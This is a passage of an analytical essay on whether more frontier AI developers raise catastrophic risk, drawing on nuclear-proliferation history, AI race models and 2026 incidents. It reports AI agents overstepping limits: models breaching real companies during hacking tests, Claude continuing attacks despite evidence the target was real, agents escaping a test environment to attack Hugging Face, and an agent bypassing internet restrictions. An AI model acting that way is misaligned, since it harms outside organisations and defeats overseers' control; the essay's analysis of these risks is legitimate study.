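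The fault may have affected more than four companies. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in August Irregular would not say whether it had affected any other clients. The public then knew of three companies. Google's case became public six weeks later, although Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Anyone using public information to compare the safety of AI companies in August would have missed Google's case.

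Anthropic has been the most forthcoming. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had ended in a breach. Irregular's own report gave no total for all its clients, and a computer scientist at the University of Surrey accused the company of wording it so that several breaches sounded like one. The criticism has some merit, because "one issue" describes the cause accurately but leaves out how many organisations were harmed. Like the United States in the collections of nuclear near misses, Anthropic has the most detailed record of failure because it looked hardest and published what it found.

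### Four developers, one contractor

A shared contractor makes the four developers a poor sample, much as the three warning signals at Thule would have been poor confirmation of one another, because one mistake can affect them all. Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of related cases is worth. If n cases have an average correlation r with one another, they carry about as much information as

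n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. With four developers and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. The breaches are therefore close to a single observation about how one contractor set up its tests, and they say little about how careful Google is compared with Meta. The same clustering occurs inside Anthropic's figures, where four of the six runs reached the same company for the same reason, an accidental match between its name and an invented one in the exercise.

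If a fifth developer had hired Irregular that spring, there might well have been more breaches, but they would all have come from the same mistake, which belongs to the shared hazard in the earlier formula. The fifth developer would still have added risk, because once the fault existed, every additional client brought more test runs and a different model, and so more chances for the fault to do serious damage. If it had run as many comparable tests as Anthropic reviewed, we would expect about six more breaches.

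There are practical reasons to expect more of these shared faults. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, quotes an AI executive who says that developers don't want to evaluate their own models and that few outside organisations can test the most advanced ones. He names Irregular, METR and Apollo Research. Independent testing is a sensible safeguard for each developer, but with so few testers, a new developer is likely to share one with its competitors.

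The contractor that spread the fault to its clients also passed on the warning. Antena 3 reports that Anthropic was the first to flag the problem and that Meta learned of its own case from the contractor, Irregular. This supports the optimists, because one developer found a flaw that others had missed, and more clients means more people who might notice. But the breaches happened in May, and Anthropic started the review that found them only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Four of the world's richest technology companies missed the fault for about two months, though they had a better chance of finding it than any newcomer would have had.

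### Precursors or smaller harms?

An incident is a precursor of catastrophe if it is an early step in a chain of events that would end in catastrophe if the later safeguards also failed. The false alarm of 1983 was a precursor because it started a procedure designed to end in a nuclear launch. Many harmful events are not precursors. A company can have few minor injuries and still be heading for an explosion, as BP's Texas City refinery was before the 2005 disaster, because workers' slips and refinery explosions have different causes.

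StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that some specialists think people have exaggerated the seriousness of the breaches at Irregular's clients. The models were instructed to find and exploit weaknesses in a realistic setting, and they did. Constantin similarly calls the case a failure of containment rather than an escape. This is right about the models' aims, since they attacked because they were told to, and nothing in these reports suggests that they resisted being stopped. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in is a better candidate for a precursor, because those agents broke out of their test environment to pursue something nobody had asked for.

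Two features of the Irregular cases could contribute to a catastrophe, though. One is that nobody noticed the breaches for so long. A developer can't stop what its system is doing without knowing about it, whatever the system's aims are. Even the specialists who played down the breaches said that someone should have been monitoring outbound traffic and should have halted the tests at once.

The other is how the models dealt with doubt. According to The Blaze, in all four runs against the company with the unlucky name, Claude came across evidence that its target was real and carried on. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. Petrov faced the opposite problem, a false warning that looked real, and his doubts made him hold back. The four runs directly tested an AI system's own judgement as the last safeguard, the role Petrov's judgement played, and it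 failed in all of them.

Under Hellman's method, a loss of control that began this way would require four steps: a model gets out, people fail to notice, the model is capable of harm on a huge scale, and nobody can stop it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the first two steps and almost none about the last two. More developers would mean more test runs and so more chances for a model to get out. Whether they would also make the last two steps more likely depends on how capable the newcomers' models are and how quickly each company can shut its systems down, and a count of breaches measures neither.

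## Do rival AI developers restrain one another or push one another to take risks?

A new AI developer can add risk through its own models and tests, but it may also change how the existing developers behave. Optimists think rivals prevent any one developer or AI system from dominating, while pessimists think rivals push each other to go faster and take less care.

### The case for many developers

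OpenAI's founders began with the optimists' argument. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, they wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "many, many AIs" were far more likely to stop the occasional bad actor than one AI was to overpower everything else. Musk added that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

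The founders soon became less sure. In January 2016 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised in the charter that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

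Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, compares good AI systems to the police. He told TIME in 2024 that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, smarter and better-behaved ones would take it down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, found the idea of a balance among many AIs interesting but feared it was "an inherently unstable equilibrium", because he had seen how hard it was to keep power dispersed within Ethereum. In the same essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), he put more trust in defensive acceleration (speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software).

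The most detailed recent version is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 10 August 2026. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He also argues that a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that people would use such hackers to secure their own systems if everyone had one. He wants many AI agents with different goals to check one another, and several frontier developers whose models have different values. He considers it most dangerous for a leading company to train powerful models and keep them to itself. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out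 days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

Most of Zuckerberg's examples are about how many people use AI, not how many companies build it. One developer could supply everybody with an AI lawyer, and a billion agents running on the same model might all have the same fault. Only his remark about several developers with different values directly supports having more developers.

### Defence instead of deterrence

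LeCun's police and Buterin's vaccines would work by defeating an attack rather than by deterring it, in Waltz's sense, with the threat of punishment. This avoids one problem with applying Waltz's argument to loss of control, because an AI system that doesn't care about punishment can still lose to a stronger defence.

Defence against AI attacks has to be much more reliable than nuclear deterrence. Waltz thought that a small chance of retaliation was enough to prevent an attack. A defence that stops 90% of AI attacks still lets one in ten through, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

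The hope that no developer will dominate is closer to Waltz's general theory of international politics, in which states balance against any state that threatens to overpower the rest. Balancing works only while the others are strong enough to resist, so it depends on how large the leader's advantage is as well as the number of developers.

### Racing to the precipice

The pessimists' best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

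A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is large, a weak team gains little by neglecting safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth es to it, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now runs an extra risk ε of turning that win into a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

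es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

Adding a team leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but reduces the downside, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won. Only one team builds the AI in this model, so the added risk comes from every team becoming less careful rather than from extra attempts. The break-even condition requires the opposite, that teams become more careful.

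Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. The formula depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Several companies that could accept each other's success may be no more dangerous than two hostile governments.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two very different races:

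| What each team knows | Reckless race (µ = 1, e = 1), two teams | Same, five teams | Skilled race (µ = 5, e = 0.5), two teams | Same, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, but it has to reduce its safety if the second-best team is close behind. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1), so the leader has to take more risks as more teams join.

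More teams mean more danger, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks. The winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two, so the risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3%.

The model assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slower. A lone developer would therefore run no risk, which is hard to believe if nobody yet knows how to control very advanced AI. The model is more useful for understanding how competition changes the risk than for estimating its size.

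*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. How the gap between them affects the risk depends on how hostile they are, although Hatz's review describes the paper as finding closely matched competitors especially dangerous. If hostility is moderate, or the state behind is not very capable, that state waits, and the shared risk rises when it catches up. If hostility is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it deploys early to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

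In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. They had much less to lose than an AI company does, but the result suggests that a struggling newcomer could be more dangerous than its modest capabilities imply.

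### Could competitors slow down together?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that companies go too fast because each wants to beat the others and counts only its own share of the losses its speed may cause. In the paper's main scenario, the three-company race described earlier, a common limit on research would stretch development from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Adding companies makes each one go faster if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each company instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

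The same model can also be used, unexpectedly, to argue for open source. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common limit. But Zuckerberg promises only to release some of Meta's AI models, which is far less openness than this would require. Publication would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the models.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how two companies may slow down without any rule requiring it. The leader races until it is a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The paper also shows that the threat of a future race can give companies a reason to hold back now. This is the closest thing to deterrence between AI developers, because each company holds back partly because it fears how the other would respond.

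This works only if the danger is high enough. Suppose that racing together would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety advances at half the speed of full development. The companies would do better to keep pace with safety only if racing carried an effective hazard of more than 5% a year. The companies in the model care only about their own lost profits, so the rest of us would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard.

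The two models also differ on the effect of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while the two companies in the other model can watch each other and respond. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if companies can react quickly when a rival speeds up. A tenth company would make this harder, because the other nine would have to watch it too and any of the ten could restart the race.

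### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest sign of competitive pressure. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But each strong new competitor makes a significant lead less likely, and therefore also makes a pause under this policy less likely. The change alone does not show that Anthropic took a risk it would otherwise have refused.

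Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work that summer. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped some of the training for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses show that rival developers do sometimes slow down. But they are weak evidence that rivals restrain each other, because both companies had just discovered that their own models had broken into other organisations.

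OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around its internet restrictions on the 20th, the company said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

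This is the strongest evidence against the pessimists, because OpenAI, a leading developer, gave up a release while its competitors were close. Those competitors did not wait for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th, though with restricted access. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, because it also had commercial and legal reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a senator was already investigating the company. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have stopped sooner with fewer rivals.

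Competition may also have raised standards that month. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman promised to match that commitment.

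One company's promise led a rival to make the same promise within days, as an optimist would hope. But it was only a promise, and its value depends on what the evaluators can see and whether anyone acts on their findings. Letting evaluators in also delays a company much less than slowing development would. Anthropic left the pace of development to an agreement with others. Zuckerberg soon implied that the industry had no need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security.

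The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September commits them to safety controls and audits, but it does not fill this gap because, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out, it has no penalties and no limit on speed. In that paper's main scenario, even forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%. A limit that one company adopts alone also achieves much less than a common one, because its rivals slow down only partly.

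The more developers there are, the harder it is for them to agree on a common limit. For illustration, if each developer independently had a 90% chance of accepting a limit, all of them would accept it 59% of the time if there were five developers and 35% of the time if there were ten. A government could impose the limit instead, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that intervention might mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

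### Can good AI systems stop a bad one?

The optimists' hope of defence is most plausible for software. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face relied on widely available AI models to repair its systems after the July break-in. That is a benefit of having more than one developer, although the models helped only after the agents had got in.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Better AI could have saved only a few days of design, since testing and manufacturing took most of the time. Zuckerberg proposes faster drug approval and tighter control of dangerous materials. Both would help, but they don't depend on the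 number of AI developers.

The guards may also share the faults of the systems they are supposed to watch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite recognising that it was unethical. They all came from one company, so the attack is little evidence of whether a competitor's model would have objected, but it shows that having many agents is not a safeguard in itself. Models from different companies would be better guards if they really differed, but if the companies train them in similar ways, they may miss the same attack or fall for the same trick.

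In response to the worry about faults, Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust an AI agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, somebody must have worked out how to align them with their users. I don't find this convincing, because everyday use only shows how an agent behaves when its user can correct it, and the danger is that it might behave worse if it could get away with it.

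His essay also contains a serious objection to his own argument. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, a company that does not give them a lot of computing power to do so will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and would therefore need only about 1% of the world's computing power to outmatch everyone else combined. Zuckerberg wants people to direct the "significant majority" of computing power, but even 99% would not be enough unless the improvement quickly reached everyone else.

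He hopes that several companies might reach this point at about the same time and check one another. But he admits that people may have no way to count on the goodwill of AI systems they don't direct. Even if several uncontrolled systems competed, people would not necessarily be safer. His solution also requires every company to keep up in self-improvement, which is the race the pessimists fear. Rendall and colleagues cite his call to speed up American innovation and slow foreign rivals as part of the talk of a race with China.

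### The danger of a single developer

The pessimists' models leave out the danger of having too few developers. A company or government that controlled the only superintelligence might use it to take power. *Against racing to AGI* counts this as a catastrophic risk. Better safety research could not prevent it, because the AI would be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares an American national project with today's lightly regulated companies. It rates the risk of misuse as high with the companies but low under the national project, which could keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It rates the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high under the project and medium with the companies, and the risk of losing control as high in both cases. These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but they show why merging all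 the developers into one would not simply remove the risks of a race.

Some people reject the choice between one developer and many. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) quotes a reply to Zuckerberg from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He wants governments to pause advanced AI and encourage tools that people can control. If the pause held, nobody could use a superintelligence to dominate others. But the pause would need enforcement, and whoever enforced it would also have considerable power.

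The danger of concentrated power is a strong reason to have a second developer, and probably a third, but a much weaker reason to have a tenth. If each rival has an independent 50% chance of stopping a developer or AI system that is trying to take over, the first rival adds 50 percentage points of protection, the second adds 25 and the ninth adds only 0.2. If the rivals share weaknesses, the later ones add even less. The rivals' capabilities also matter, since nine companies far behind the leader may be less able to stop it than one close behind.

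## What does one more AI developer add that one more nuclear state does not?

The nuclear estimates so far are based on numbers of states and years because an arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists. Even a state that builds nothing new can face a crisis or a false alarm. AI systems in use are a continuing danger too, but loss of control can also happen when a developer trains or deploys a more capable system. A developer may do that once in two years or several times in one, so the number of developers is a poor measure of how often the world is exposed to the danger.

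### Years and attempts

Suppose that training and deploying a new frontier system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and that each developer's systems in use together add 0.5% a year. (The risks here and below are illustrative.) A developer that releases four new systems in a year runs a 4.4% risk, the same as three developers combined that release one each. Someone who counted only developers would think the three were three times as dangerous as the one.

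Eight states have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, about half of them by the United States, so the number of states that tested is a poor guide to how many chances there were for a test to go wrong. AI models also far outnumber the main developers. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, though most of these were probably not among the most capable of their time.

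Counting attempts also changes the break-even condition. If nine developers each release four systems a year, there are 36 attempts. A tenth developer that releases one system raises the total to 37, and the risk per attempt has to fall by only about 3% to offset this. But if its arrival also leads each of the other nine to release one extra system, the total rises to 46, and the risk per attempt has to fall by 22%. Nine of the ten extra attempts come from the established developers.

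If the world's chip supply limits the number of large training runs each year, a tenth developer takes chips from the others, and the total number of runs may hardly rise. A new nuclear arsenal doesn't shrink the existing ones in this way.

### Would the first bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Attempts also differ in how much they risk. The best nuclear example predates the first nuclear state. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear explosion would create heat unprecedented on Earth. That heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

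*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Oppenheimer took the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, said in an interview quoted by *Nautilus* that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute".

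The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Bethe's estimates suggested that the first bomb would not produce the temperature or pressure needed. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not rule out ignition when they tested the bomb in July 1945, as *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out.

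That test largely settled the question for every state that later built a similar bomb. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan, where the air is the same as in New Mexico. The main American report on the problem stayed secret until the 1970s, but Soviet scientists didn't need it to know that the American test hadn't ignited the atmosphere. If the risk of ignition had been 5% beforehand, all of that risk would have come from the first test and none from the second state, as in the earlier formula when the hazard is entirely shared.

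The test did not settle whether a much larger bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues calculated that burning air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, but the margin narrowed at higher temperatures, and they made an exception for bombs far more powerful than those then planned. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that they ended their report by admitting that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work. That same year, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea.

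In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the fusion reactions and found them less likely than Teller had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, and the air did not ignite. A 1979 study ruled out igniting the air or the sea under any circumstances. The oceans would burn only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone exploded a bomb of 20 million megatons.

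Wiescher and Langanke say the fear lasted throughout the test programme. Wellerstein finds little evidence that it troubled the scientists much after the 1940s, partly because they were learning how hard it was to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose. Both accounts suggest that the physicists drew reassurance from understanding why the reaction would not spread, as well as from surviving tests.

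Teller thought that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because in 1945 the scientists had to extrapolate further from what they knew. This suggests judging an attempt by how far it goes beyond earlier ones. But even experienced designers can be wrong. In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo exploded with three times the predicted force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. Ord takes this as a reason to doubt that the scientists had managed the ignition risk well in 1945, since they made such an error after nine years of testing and with far more knowledge.

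### What one AI success tells other developers

When a company trains an AI system at a new level of capability and nothing goes wrong, its competitors may learn something about their own risk. They learn most if they use a similar method, aim for no greater capability, and give their systems similar freedom to act. A newcomer that meets these conditions is in roughly the Soviet Union's position in 1949, when it tested a close copy of a bomb the United States had already exploded. If it overtakes the leader or tries a new method, it has less evidence to rely on and is closer to the position of the hydrogen bomb's designers.

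Even an AI developer that closely copied another would learn less than the Soviet scientists did. Under the same conditions, ignition would have happened every time or not at all, and within moments. A flawed training method might lead to catastrophe with only a few of the systems it produces. A dangerous system might also behave well for months because it has had no opportunity to do harm, and its developer would wrongly count it as a success.

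The effect on the count depends on how reliably a dangerous method reveals itself. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a method is dangerous and that, if it is, each system built with it has a probability d of causing a catastrophe. After k systems without a catastrophe, the chance that the method is dangerous is

0.05(1 − d)^k / (0.05(1 − d)^k + 0.95)

For ignition, d was 1, so one success reduced the chance to zero. If d is 10%, one success reduces it only from 5% to 4.5%, and ten reduce it to 1.8%. If each developer builds one system, the first adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, the second adds 0.45 and the tenth adds about 0.2. Later developers therefore add less risk than the independent formula implies, but more than they would if one success ruled out the danger.

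Competitors also have to find out what the first developer learned. British and German physicists both mismeasured how well graphite works in a reactor and rejected graphite as a result. The Americans measured it correctly and told the British, but the Germans never discovered their mistake. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Having several projects made it more likely that somebody would measure graphite correctly, but only those who heard the result benefited.

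The same secrecy prevented outsiders from checking the ignition calculations. The Germans had a similar worry that a fission reaction might never stop. Albert Speer, their armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer. Ord suggests that the Americans could have asked a second team to study ignition independently and another to argue against going ahead. An AI company can get a second opinion in a similar way, and the reviewers don't need to train a rival system.

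An apparent success may also lead to more attempts. Ord considers the feasibility of a bomb one of the most important atomic secrets, because governments were reluctant to spend enormous sums on something that might never work. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. The first AI system of a new kind would similarly show competitors that the investment pays, perhaps long before anyone knew whether the system was safe.

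### Fissile material, chips and copies

Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and they did, although knowledge of how to build them spread quickly. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within about two months to two years. The stolen documents ran to 10,000 pages, by one Soviet estimate. Yet the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, and the French and Chinese bombs took another decade or more. Scientific research made up only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, while about 80% went to the sites that made the uranium and plutonium. A government whose spies had obtained a bomb design still had to build plants to make the material.

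Political barriers came later. As Robichaud explains in Asterisk, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and India's test in 1974 led exporting countries to agree on which nuclear goods needed international safeguards. Such measures probably helped cause the slow spread that Waltz's argument required, but they took about three decades to become strong. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) thinks such treaties may be too slow for AI.

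Followers arrive much sooner in AI than in nuclear weapons. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in capability was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

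How far open models lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. Even if the true average were eight months, that would be a sixth of the time the Soviet Union took to follow the United States in testing an atomic bomb. Governments and companies therefore have little time to get used to one newcomer before the next arrives.

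Epoch's figure measures how soon outsiders can get a copy, not how soon another company can reach the frontier. Someone who downloads a model can use or modify it but may be unable to build a better one. Copies therefore mainly increase the risk of misuse and the ongoing danger from systems in use, and add much less to the number of attempts to build frontier systems.

A company that wants to reach the frontier itself still needs advanced chips, and critics of the nuclear analogy disagree about how much of a barrier this is. Klyman and Piliero consider computing power the one part of AI that governments can control, since the United States and China have more than two-thirds of it. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) deny that AI has any equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They cite large-scale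 smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They also think Chinese companies may eventually make comparable chips, and they expect better algorithms to reduce the need for them. They are probably right that chips are a weaker barrier than fissile material. But they also accept that export controls delay a country's competitors, and even a short delay matters at the frontier.

Controls on chips do little to protect a model once somebody has trained it. A thief who copies the model's weights needs only enough computing power to run it. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

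A developer can't take back weights that it has published. South Africa ended the danger from its six nuclear weapons by dismantling them, but if an AI company published its best model and then went out of business, every copy would remain in use. The number of developers can therefore fall while much of the risk they created remains. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a developer limits the risk by withdrawing all its systems after a scare, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights.

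It takes only one developer to make a model public. In March 1939, Leo Szilard and Teller wanted to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and Enrico Fermi wanted to publish. Fermi accepted the majority's decision, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and by late April nobody could contain the news. Ord connects such cases with what Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the one with the most favourable view of the consequences decides for everyone. Each additional AI developer might release a model that the others would have held back.

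### How far a failure reaches, and what a developer offers

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, but the damage stayed within one region. A nuclear state endangers the whole world mostly because one use could lead to many. If a state has a 0.5% annual chance of using a nuclear weapon, and one use in five would grow into a civilisational disaster, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of such a disaster.

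AI failures can stay local too, as the break-ins of 2026 did. But the share of failures that spread probably rises with a system's capability, because a system that can copy itself and break into other computers may act in many countries at once. A newcomer at the frontier might therefore add much more to the risk of an AI catastrophe than one with weak models, even if it has far fewer accidents. Counting both developers and incidents would not capture this difference.

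AI's civilian value also makes companies more eager to develop it. Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but Horowitz and Kahn note that it supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and a power station can run without bomb-grade material. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Helpful and harmful AI can't be separated in this way. According to Klyman and Piliero, a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

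Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful incrementally. A company can therefore profit from a small improvement on its last model, or from a good model that is not the best, so entering the market may still be profitable when there are already nine developers.

Apart from the reduction in war that Waltz hoped for, a tenth nuclear state offers the rest of the world very little. A tenth AI developer might give the public better or cheaper services, which could justify accepting some extra risk.

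But most of these services, like Zuckerberg's AI lawyers, don't require more companies to build frontier models, so it can still be possible to separate using AI from developing it, even if good uses can't be separated from bad ones. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and restrict essential inputs to countries that didn't join. If it worked, people could have many of the benefits without a tenth frontier developer, though they would have to rely on the existing developers to share those benefits on fair terms.

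### Is the nuclear analogy still useful?

Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. They would rather learn from agreements that limit behaviour without banning a technology, such as the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Horowitz and Kahn go further and call AI policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed. They write that AI is "not a weapon at all" and prefer the kind of standards that govern medicines or civil aviation.

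Hatz argues that such differences can make the comparison more useful, because we learn from working out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but software would be much harder to monitor because it changes quickly and spreads easily. Some researchers have therefore proposed controlling advanced chips, which are physical objects with few suppliers. They borrow the idea of controlling an essential input, but recognise that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

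Hatz and the critics disagree less than it seems, because the critics mainly object to copying nuclear policies, while Hatz defends comparing the two fields. But Hatz doesn't fully answer Horowitz and Kahn's practical complaint that work on an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency takes effort away from more promising work. Politicians may also remember only that AI is like the bomb and miss the differences that a careful scholar can learn from.

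In the dispute over numbers, the critics' objections weaken Waltz's side of the analogy more than Sagan's. Waltz relied on nuclear weapons spreading slowly and keeping their value when newer models appear, and the critics deny that either is true of AI. Sagan's argument was about how large organisations handle dangerous technology, and there is no reason to expect AI developers to have fewer accidents just because AI is commercial, easy to copy and useful for many purposes.
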